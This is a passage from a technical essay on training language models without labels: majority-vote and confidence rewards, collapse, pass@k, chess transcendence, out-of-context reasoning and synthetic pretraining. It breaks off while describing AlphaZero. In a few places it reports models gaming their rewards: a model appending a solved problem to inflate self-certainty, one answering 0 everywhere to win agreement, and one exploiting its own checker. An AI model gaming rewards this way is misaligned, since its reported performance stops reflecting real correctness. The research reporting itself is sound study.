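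All of these methods assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident or consistent. Agarwal and colleagues found that, without labelled training data, Qwen2.5 did poorly on a task about individual people's values, and entropy minimization did not improve its performance.

### Gains by model family

Most of the early successes were with Qwen models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zuo and colleagues also tested TTRL on other families. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, before and after training. AIME 2024 is a difficult American school competition, and MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems.

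| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

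Models outside the Qwen family also improve, but mostly by less. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well with TTRL as when it trained on the correct answers to the same test. Scores changed little on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with differences between −1.4 and +4.9 points for the six models tested. This is plausibly because GPQA depends more on knowing facts, which a vote can't supply.

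Intuitor showed a similar pattern when Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 maths problems and compared it with ordinary GRPO, which used the correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with Intuitor and to 63.6% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6% with Intuitor and 49.4% with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model rose from 30.2% to 37.2% and 37.4%. Although the training used only maths problems, Intuitor also raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on a programming test from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO slightly lowered it.

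Agarwal and colleagues report that entropy minimization improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about as much as training on 60,000 labelled examples. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, perhaps because it had less mathematical knowledge to begin with. The researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop their reinforcement learning runs early, so these runs probably relied on some labels.

### How much of the gain is new ability

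Some of these improvements have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 0.2% of GSM8K's school maths problems when Zhao and colleagues presented them in a chat format, because it tended to produce repetitive nonsense. Training with Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%. The model could not have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must mostly have learned to respond sensibly to the format.

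TTRL seems to have removed a similar obstacle in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before training, this model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, so its score hardly depended on difficulty. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, and many probably hit the 3,072-token limit. After training, those solutions averaged about 620 tokens and the model solved 71% of the easiest problems. It solved only 39% of the hardest, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that its prior knowledge was insufficient for the harder questions.

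The third method of Agarwal and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of elicitation. It sharpens the model's probabilities as the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't teach the model anything. Yet with this method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or exceeded GPT-4o on SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming.

### Random rewards

A more serious problem for the Qwen results is that rewards carrying no information about the answers can produce similar gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues argue that a quirk of GRPO reinforces whatever a model already tends to do, and that this model already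 had a useful habit of reasoning in code.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* gives another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had memorised some of the test problems in pretraining. Under either explanation, a large gain for Qwen on MATH-500 does not show that a majority vote or a confidence score gave the model useful information, so researchers need to compare each reward with a random one.

Zhao and colleagues did make this comparison, and random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on the model and the training setup, and it can't explain Intuitor's gains on that model. Contamination can't explain everything either. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated text. Entropy minimization still improved its reasoning substantially, with one unlabelled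 example and about ten weight updates. This improvement again looks like elicitation, because so little training can hardly have taught the model much mathematics.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem give the right answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the other 30% give various wrong answers. In a typical sample of 64 solutions, about 19 are right and 26 give that same wrong answer, which wins the vote. Those 26 solutions get a reward of 1, and the 19 correct ones get 0.

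He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, then fully optimising this reward changes it to

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta=1$, the shared error rises from 40% to 64% and the right answer falls from 30% to 18%. If the process starts again from there, the error reaches 83% and the right answer falls to 8%. Real training moves only part of the way with each update, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely. The proof doesn't depend on whether that answer is right.

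They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed between right and wrong.

Zuo and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may do less harm than one would expect because of what they call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, the vote chose the right label for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most did not match the wrong label and therefore correctly received a reward of 0.

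The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because training can reinforce an error even when most rewards are correct. Suppose that 5% of the solutions to a problem are right, 15% share one error and the other 80% give various wrong answers. The solutions with the shared error get a reward of 1, and all the others get 0. That reward is correct for the 80%, but training still makes the shared error more likely.

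Even so, training on wrong labels can improve a model's performance on *other* problems. He and colleagues selected 32 problems for which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps of training, none of the labels matched the correct answers, but the model had improved on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions. The content of the labels can't explain this improvement. Like the random rewards, the labels seem to have made the model rely more on its usual methods, which helped on problems where those methods worked.

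### Collapse

The improvement often doesn't last. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that training on majority votes at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent at the expense of correctness, and its performance could collapse completely.

The easiest way to be consistent is to give the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a copy of Qwen2.5-3B that did this after 846 steps of training on science problems. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model's working correctly arrived at 68.4 grams. On another about the maximum speed of a wheel, its working contained the right expression. In both cases the model gave 0 as its final answer. All the sampled solutions agreed, so they all received the full reward.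 The model could apparently still solve the problems, but it had learned during training not to report the correct answers.

He et al. studied how general the problem is by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with five label-free rewards, including majority vote, self-certainty and two forms of entropy. Training with majority vote initially matched or exceeded the accuracy of training with correct answers. The model's agreement with itself then kept rising while its accuracy fell.

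Different rewards failed in different ways. A reward for the total probability of a solution led to very short solutions, because each extra token lowers the total. The entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Training with majority vote or self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found through careful tuning, the model trained with majority vote collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

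Stability also varied between models. With majority vote as the reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. A Qwen model of similar size that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning remained stable throughout. In the two pairs that He and colleagues compared, the larger model collapsed sooner. This is discouraging for using such rewards on superhuman models, although two pairs are not much evidence. Rewarding self-certainty also failed on a language model trained only on old text.

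He et al. call collapse inevitable, which somewhat overstates their results. Some of their runs did not collapse during the time tested, and self-certainty stayed stable under several settings, though it brought little improvement. Training on 128 problems or fewer was also stable, probably because the model changed less. This may explain why TTRL does well on small test sets.

Zhao and colleagues had hoped to avoid such failures by updating the scorer along with the model. When they used a fixed copy of the original model to measure self-certainty, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its self-certainty score and ruined its accuracy after about 100 updates. This did not happen with an updated scorer. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether average self-certainty can produce lasting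 gains, and proposes using it only selectively.

Other researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise rules out unlikely answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that there was still no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

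Knowing when to stop training is also a problem. He and colleagues propose using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would benefit from training on correct answers, and say that this needs no correct labels. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give, which a user without the correct answers could not calculate directly. A person would notice something wrong with the model that always answered 0, but a model that settled on a different plausible error for each question would be harder to catch.

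### Checking an answer instead of agreeing with it

Some label-free rewards do not measure agreement. He and colleagues also used Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that uses certain numbers to reach a target. Finding the expression may take many attempts, but checking it takes one calculation. They had the model check its own expressions and used its judgments as rewards.

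This worked much better than an entropy reward. The rewards became less accurate at around step 200, as the model started to exploit its own checking, but they recovered and performance kept improving. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% to over 80%. The base version was less reliable and learned with only one of two checking prompts.

Running a program is safer still, because the program doesn't change as the model trains. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such checks to TTRL so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. These methods still need no human labels, but they use information from outside the model. They also work only where someone can specify what counts as a correct answer.

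### Can a model outgrow its own vote?

If a model simply became certain of its initial majority answers, its accuracy could not exceed that of its initial majority vote. TTRL does exceed it. He and colleagues sampled 1,024 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the majority answer was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL, a single solution was right 68.1% of the time. (The paper labels these results AIME 2024, but the second figure is identical to Zuo and colleagues' result on AMC, so the label is probably a mistake.)

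He and colleagues take this as evidence that TTRL genuinely improves the model. The result also means that the majority answer must have changed on many problems, which violates an assumption of their theorem. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem can improve its answers to others, and later votes then use those improved answers.

This still doesn't settle whether TTRL creates a capability. The original model might have solved the extra problems in a minority of its attempts, in which case the solutions were already within its accessible support (the behaviours it can practically produce). The usual test is to give the original model many attempts at each problem.

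### Counting many attempts

If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.001$, this is 0.1% for one attempt, about 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on correct answers, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them.

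Two invented problems show how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, while the trained model solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 47.5% and the base model 15.5%. With 1,000 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A. Training has made the model more reliable, but it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly helps models find solutions they could already produce. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve.

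Pass@k has a weakness, since a correct final answer may be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. He and colleagues point out that on multiple-choice questions, pass@k approaches 100% for any model as $k$ grows. Yue and colleagues checked some of the rare successes by hand and found that most of those problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

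### Longer training and combined skills

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* that most studies stop training too soon and use too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with measures to keep it from settling too early on one way of answering. The trained model often did better than its base model even when both had many attempts at each problem, and it solved some logic puzzles that the base model failed every time.

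ProRL's results agree with those of Yue and colleagues more than the dispute suggests. Its gains were largest where the base model started out weak. On some maths tests, the trained model did no better than the base model, or did worse, when both were allowed many attempts. Maths competitions are well represented on the web, so a base model may already have most of the relevant methods. Reinforcement learning would then have more to add on unfamiliar puzzles.

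In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no pretraining text could explain them. They taught a Llama model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in its training. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the combined problems had this effect.

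This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill, in this case combining functions, although the model had to be taught the functions first. Qu's experiment with digit strings suggests a limit, because reinforcement learning there apparently needed at least a few initial successes.

Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, particularly where checking a solution is easier than demonstrating one, but they deny that the reward alone creates them.

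### What reweighting can do

The limits of the reward alone follow from a formula that Li and Liu use for reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model:

$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of response $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $q(y)$ is the probability after ideal training. Ideal training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward.

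Suppose the correct answer is 100,000 times rarer than a wrong rival. For the two to become equally likely, the correct answer's reward must be higher by

$$\beta\ln(100{,}000)\approx 11.5\,\beta$$

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a penalty of $\beta=0.1$ makes the reward advantage $10\beta$. This multiplies the correct answer's odds against its rival by about 22,000 but still leaves it 4.5 times rarer. Halving the penalty to $\beta=0.05$ makes the correct answer almost 5,000 times more common than the rival. A moderate change in the penalty can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly, even though the base model already had it.

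In practice the penalty is often much weaker than this (Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.005), so finding the correct answer at all is the harder part. If the wrong answer has a probability of one half, the correct answer has a probability of 1 in 200,000. A program that draws 64 samples per visit to the question would draw the correct answer in about one visit in 3,100, and it can't reward that answer until then. If the base model gives the correct answer zero probability, the formula can't raise it, whatever the reward.

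Nearly all the evidence in this dispute comes from training with verified answers, and self-supervised rewards are at a further disadvantage. A verifier can recognise a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. A majority vote gives it a reward of 0 and gives a reward of 1 to whatever is most common, so the odds move in the wrong direction. One of the entropy rewards that Agarwal and colleagues tested is simply the logarithm of the solution's probability. If that reward stays fixed at the base model's values, the formula becomes

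$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, this squares every ratio, so a solution that was 100,000 times rarer than another becomes 10 billion times rarer. No value of $\beta$ makes the rarer solution the more common one.

The formula considers one question at a time, so it leaves out how training on one question changes the answers to others. Those changes are how TTRL could do better than its own majority vote, and they are the most likely way for a self-supervised reward to add an ability. A good test would be to repeat Yuan and colleagues' experiment on invented functions with majority votes in place of the correct outputs, and see whether the model still learns to combine functions or only becomes more confident in its mistakes.

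## Models that know more than any of their sources

TTRL takes a vote among many answers from one model. A model that imitates many people can combine their answers in a similar way, and the result may be better than any of them could produce alone. The knowledge is then in the training data as a whole, although no single source contains it.

### A chess model that beats the players it imitates

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. Their collection held about a billion games, but each model trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. Ratings are calculated from players' results, and stronger players have higher ratings. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given a board, the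 rules or the players' ratings.

Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The model limited to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model limited to 1000 reached about 1450, which is 450 points above the best player in its data. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage scores about 93% against the weaker player. Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*, meaning that a model does better on average than the best expert who contributed to its data. The model limited to 1500 did not achieve it.

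### Choosing the likeliest move

The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. If the model gives move $y$ the probability $p(y)$, then sampling at temperature $\tau$ usually means choosing it with probability

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. The ratings of about 1500 are for a temperature of 0.001.

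Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't outperform its best source at a temperature of 1. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally, all facing the same kinds of position. The imitator $\hat f$ behaves like a player chosen at random for each move, so its average reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

A lower temperature changes this. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six worse moves 10% of the time. The best move is then the most likely by a wide margin. The middle column of the table shows how often a perfect imitator of these players would play it. The last column shows how often the imitator would play it if the players still went wrong 60% of the time but all made the same mistake.

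| Temperature | Best move, errors spread over six moves | Best move, errors all on one move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, the imitator is eventually always right, although no player is right even half the time. One player's games would be enough if that player's mistakes were this scattered. A crowd can also succeed when most of its members know nothing. If one player in ten knows the best move and the other nine choose at random among all seven moves, the players choose the best move about 23% of the time and each of the others about 13%.

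Lowering the temperature leaves the weights unchanged, so it counts as elicitation by Li and Liu's definition. Training had already given the model what it needed for 1500-level play, but sampling at a temperature of 1 mixed in the players' blunders.

In real chess, nearly every position after about move 15 occurs only once in the collection, so there is no majority move to learn. The network has to treat similar positions alike, so it must have learned something about what makes them similar. Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to evaluate the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 points in some. A player who avoids a few serious blunders can gain a lot of rating points. Even at the low temperature, the model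 chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

In the last column of the table, a lower temperature makes the model worse than the players. The players make the tempting but wrong move 60% of the time, while the model at the lower temperature makes it every time. Majority voting fails in the same way when a reasoning model's most common answer is wrong.

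Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the model limited to 1500 did not outperform its sources. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes such errors. When they counted the moves that people chose in common positions, the choices were most varied in the data limited to 1000 and least varied in the data limited to 1500, as their explanation predicts.

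This is fairly weak evidence. The common positions were mostly openings and endgames, and players can choose different moves without any of them being a mistake. All the models also had 50 million parameters, and 1500 may be about the highest rating a network of that size can reach without the board as input.

### Specialists and combinations

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the chess effect *skill denoising* and describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. They tested all three on invented facts. They replaced the names in a network of real facts with fictional ones, so the pretraining text could not have contained the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote the training paragraphs.

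In the skill denoising experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right, and the errors were random. GPT-2, a small model, answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0 after training on the writing of 100 such experts. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

*Skill selection* can work even when most people share a misconception, because a model learns from how often a claim appears in the text, not from how many people believe it. If ten people each repeat a legal myth once and one lawyer writes the correct rule thirty times, the correct rule has 75% of the mentions. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

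$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is how well expert $a$ answers question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a passage about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, experts must tend to write more on the questions they answer better. When the simulated experts mostly kept to their own subjects, GPT-2 became almost perfectly accurate with enough of them, even if each knew only 1% of the facts.

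Skill selection still depends on the specialists being right. Until 1956, biologists generally believed that humans had 48 chromosomes, but they have 46. A model trained on textbooks from 1950 would presumably answer 48 at any sampling temperature.

*Skill generalization* concerns questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know who directed a film, and another where that director was born, but neither knows where the film's director was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts, plus 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert would know. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but it scored only 34% on combinations that span experts, against 20% for simple guessing strategies such as naming the most common entity of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised the model's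 score to 37%.

The model reached over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step, here the director's name. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into skill selection, because some expert knows each step. A model may therefore need only a little written reasoning to produce a lot of the knowledge it seems to lack.

Newer models may need less written reasoning to combine facts. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has probably combined two facts internally: Swift's birth year and that year's winner. Evans also cites recent reports of models combining two or three facts this way, which he considers a notable advance on earlier results.

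### A city known only by its distances

A harder problem is to combine thousands of observations that each reveal very little. *Connecting the Dots* tested this by replacing the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random numbers. For each hidden city, the researchers chose 500 known cities and wrote differently worded questions about their distance and compass direction from it, making 25,225 training examples in total. In the paper's main example, GPT-3.5 identified City 50337 as Paris.

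They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result, so that the model could not simply match it to a figure it had memorised. The data still determined the answer. Distances to three known places are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, and with 500 of them most of the random error cancels out. If the typical error in one distance is about 120 kilometres and the known cities lie in all directions, the uncertainty along each axis of the map is roughly

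$$120\sqrt{\frac{2}{500}}\approx 8\text{ km}$$

An ideal calculation could therefore have distinguished Paris from almost any other large city, but over ten training runs, GPT-3.5 named the correct city only 56% of the time. Picking one of the five hidden cities at random would be correct 20% of the time. In multiple-choice questions about a common local food, where the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, GPT-3.5 gave the right option an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did much better, but according to the paper, the two models may differ in more than size.

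The most informative failure came when Ankara was the hidden city. GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. Istanbul is about 350 kilometres from Ankara, far more than the uncertainty in the data. The model apparently chose Istanbul because it is more famous. It could tell London from Paris, but it had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers therefore used only large, well-known cities in the main experiment, so the 56% probably overstates how well the method works for obscure places. Salience matters here as it did for CCS and ICM, since the model can give a prominent wrong answer even when the data rule it out.

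The instructions also helped by specifying that each number stood for a real city, so the model did not have to work out what kind of thing "City 50337" was. Another task removed such hints. The model received groups of three input-output pairs, each group drawn from one of two arithmetic functions, with no names for the functions and no indication that there were two. When asked afterwards which functions it had learned, GPT-3.5 did better than chance but poorly overall.

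Other tasks are further from anything the model could have memorised. In one, GPT-3.5 learned the formulas of functions from individual pairs of inputs and outputs, including unusual functions such as $x+883$. In another, the researchers trained models on single coin flips and tested whether they could distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a few examples could not have revealed the answer. The models rarely output the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability. The researchers used this difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

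### What the training changes

Evans suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases happens during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. "City 50337 is Paris" is much shorter than a list of 500 distances, and a model that already knows geography can recover the distances from it.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on a newer open model, Gemma 3 12B. They used a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they added weights to every layer, the model was almost unable to name the hidden city or function. Adding them to a single layer worked well for the function $3x+2$ and to some extent for Tokyo. But they chose the best layer by checking which one gave the right answers, which someone who did not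 know the hidden fact could not do.

Wang and colleagues then found that, in most tasks, the additional weights added nearly the same vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity whatever the text was. When they trained such a vector directly and added it only where the code name appeared, the model could also answer questions about the hidden city or function. They propose that the model already represents the relevant concept, and that fine-tuning just steers the model towards it.

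They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and one result complicates it. The vectors that training found were very different from the obvious choice, which is the difference between the model's activity for "London" and for the code name. They also differed from one training run to the next. Still, the hypothesis would explain why Ankara was difficult, if the model represents Istanbul more prominently.

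It would also limit what this kind of inference can discover. GPT-3.5 may never have read about the function $x+883$, but it could construct it from addition and a number, both of which it had learned well. A scientific concept that nobody has thought of might also be a combination of familiar parts. If it is not, fine-tuning would have no existing representation to steer the model towards, and the model would have to form a new one. The experiments on cities and functions do not test whether a model can do that.

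### Rewriting a small library

In all these experiments, the model has to make the connections while it trains. Another approach is to write the connections out first and then train on that text. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes two ways to do this.

The first deals with a collection of documents too small to learn from directly. Language models learn inefficiently from a few statements of a fact. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B, or need to see a fact thousands of times to use it reliably. Well-known subjects don't have this problem, because the web explains them in lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code as well as textbooks.

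Yang's method, *synthetic continued pretraining*, creates that variety artificially. It uses a program called EntiGraph, which works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and ideas.
2. The program picks some of these entities and asks the language model to describe how they are related, using the document as a source.
3. After many repetitions, a second model continues its pretraining on all the descriptions, mixed with some ordinary pretraining text so that it does not forget what it knew.

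A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs of entities to write about. If a novel introduces a doctor in chapter 2 and a shipwreck in chapter 9, EntiGraph may produce a passage on how the two are connected, even if no sentence in the novel mentions both.

Yang tested this on 265 books and articles, totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 turned them into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, and Llama 3 8B trained on it. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about the books without access to them. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised its accuracy by about the same number of points. Training on all 455 million tokens produced 80% of the accuracy gain that the original model got from having the books available when it answered.

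Simply paraphrasing the books repeatedly worked much less well, and the benefit of additional paraphrases soon shrank. Spelling out the connections seems to matter more than repetition in new words. The retrained model still did better than the original even when both could look up passages in the books.

However, GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B and had its own extensive training. Yang allowed this deliberately, because the aim was to learn efficiently from a small collection, but acknowledges that it leaves open whether Llama was learning from the books or from GPT-4. The method as tested was also not strictly self-supervised, because GPT-4's developers had already trained it on human feedback.

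### Synthetic text without a stronger model

Yang's second method, *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, does without the stronger model. Its premise is that ordinary pretraining mostly treats documents as unrelated, although many concern the same things. For example, a model that separately processes a research paper and a tutorial that implements the paper's method gets no direct training on how the two are related.

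The method first finds pairs of similar documents in the pretraining collection and trains a model, the synthesizer, to generate one document of each pair from the other. It then runs the synthesizer on the whole collection to produce new documents, and pretrains a model on the old and new documents together. The training signal comes entirely from the collection, without human labels or text written by an outside model.

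Yang explains the benefit with a simple statistical model in which related documents express the same underlying concept. To write a plausible second document, the synthesizer has to infer the concept from the first and express it differently. The synthetic documents are more than paraphrases, which wouldn't require inferring the concept. For instance, given a factual article about a 1984 film, the synthesizer wrote opinions and behind-the-scenes anecdotes about the film and its 2010 remake.

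To measure the gain, Yang compared three models trained with the same amount of computation. The baseline repeated a fixed set of documents, while an "oracle" had 20 times as many different documents. In one setting, this meant 10 billion unique tokens for the baseline, within a total training budget of 200 billion. The third model used synthetic bootstrapped pretraining on the baseline's documents. Its share of the oracle's advantage is

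$$\frac{\text{synthetic}-\text{baseline}}{\text{oracle}-\text{baseline}}$$

which has the same form as the PGR. On question-answering tests, the average share was about 43% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 58% for one with 6 billion.

This is a substantial gain from data the model already had. In Finzi and colleagues' terms, the synthesizer cannot add information about the world, but its computation can make existing information easier for a limited learner to use. Facts found only in the oracle's additional documents presumably account for part of the remaining gap.

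The anecdotes about the film show the same limit. If they weren't in the article, the synthesizer either learned them from other documents or made them up. Yang found factual errors in some of the synthetic documents, though the errors became less common as the synthesizer trained on more data. A false anecdote may still help a model learn how people write about films, but it isn't new knowledge about this film.

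### Facts that the data leave open

Suppose two possible worlds differ on some fact but produce exactly the same training data. Training would then produce the same model in both, apart from random variation, so the model can't be reliably right about that fact in both. More computing power, more synthetic text or a lower temperature would not help.

Suppose the training data gave only a hidden city's distances to known cities, with no compass directions, and every known city lay on the equator. Any point north of the equator would then have the same distances to those cities as its mirror image to the south. Cairo and Durban are almost mirror images, so with some error in the distances, either would fit about equally well. A model might still choose Cairo, and sometimes be right, but it would be choosing between the two by fame rather than by the distances.

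Within this limit, the methods go beyond their sources to different degrees. EntiGraph stays closest to them, because it is tested on what the books contain. The chess models play better than any player in their data, but only by making good moves more consistently. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. If the players almost never choose a brilliant sacrifice, a model that imitates them accurately gives it a very low probability, and sampling at a low temperature makes it rarer still. Identifying City 50337 goes furthest, because no training document states or even suggests which city it is, although the model relies on knowing where other cities are.

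Even when the data determine an answer, a model may not find it by imitation. A model can learn the rules of chess from the games of players rated below 1000, and the rules determine the best move in every position. But working out those moves takes an enormous amount of calculation, which the model doesn't do by imitating those players. AlphaZero learned to find much better moves by playing against itself.

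## AlphaZero: chess knowledge from self-play, taught to grandmasters

The chess models trained on weak players' games could not discover moves that those players almost never made. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, so some of what it learned was probably new to people. Researchers later tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to four of the world's best players.

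### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf p$. The other is an estimate of the final result, $v$, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are worthless. They improve as the program repeats these steps:

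1. Before each move, run 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation favours moves that have a high probability according to the network, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that the search has seldom tried.
2. Count how many simulations began with each move. The shares, $\boldsymbol\pi$, are the search's own move probabilities, and the program picks its move at random in proportion to them.
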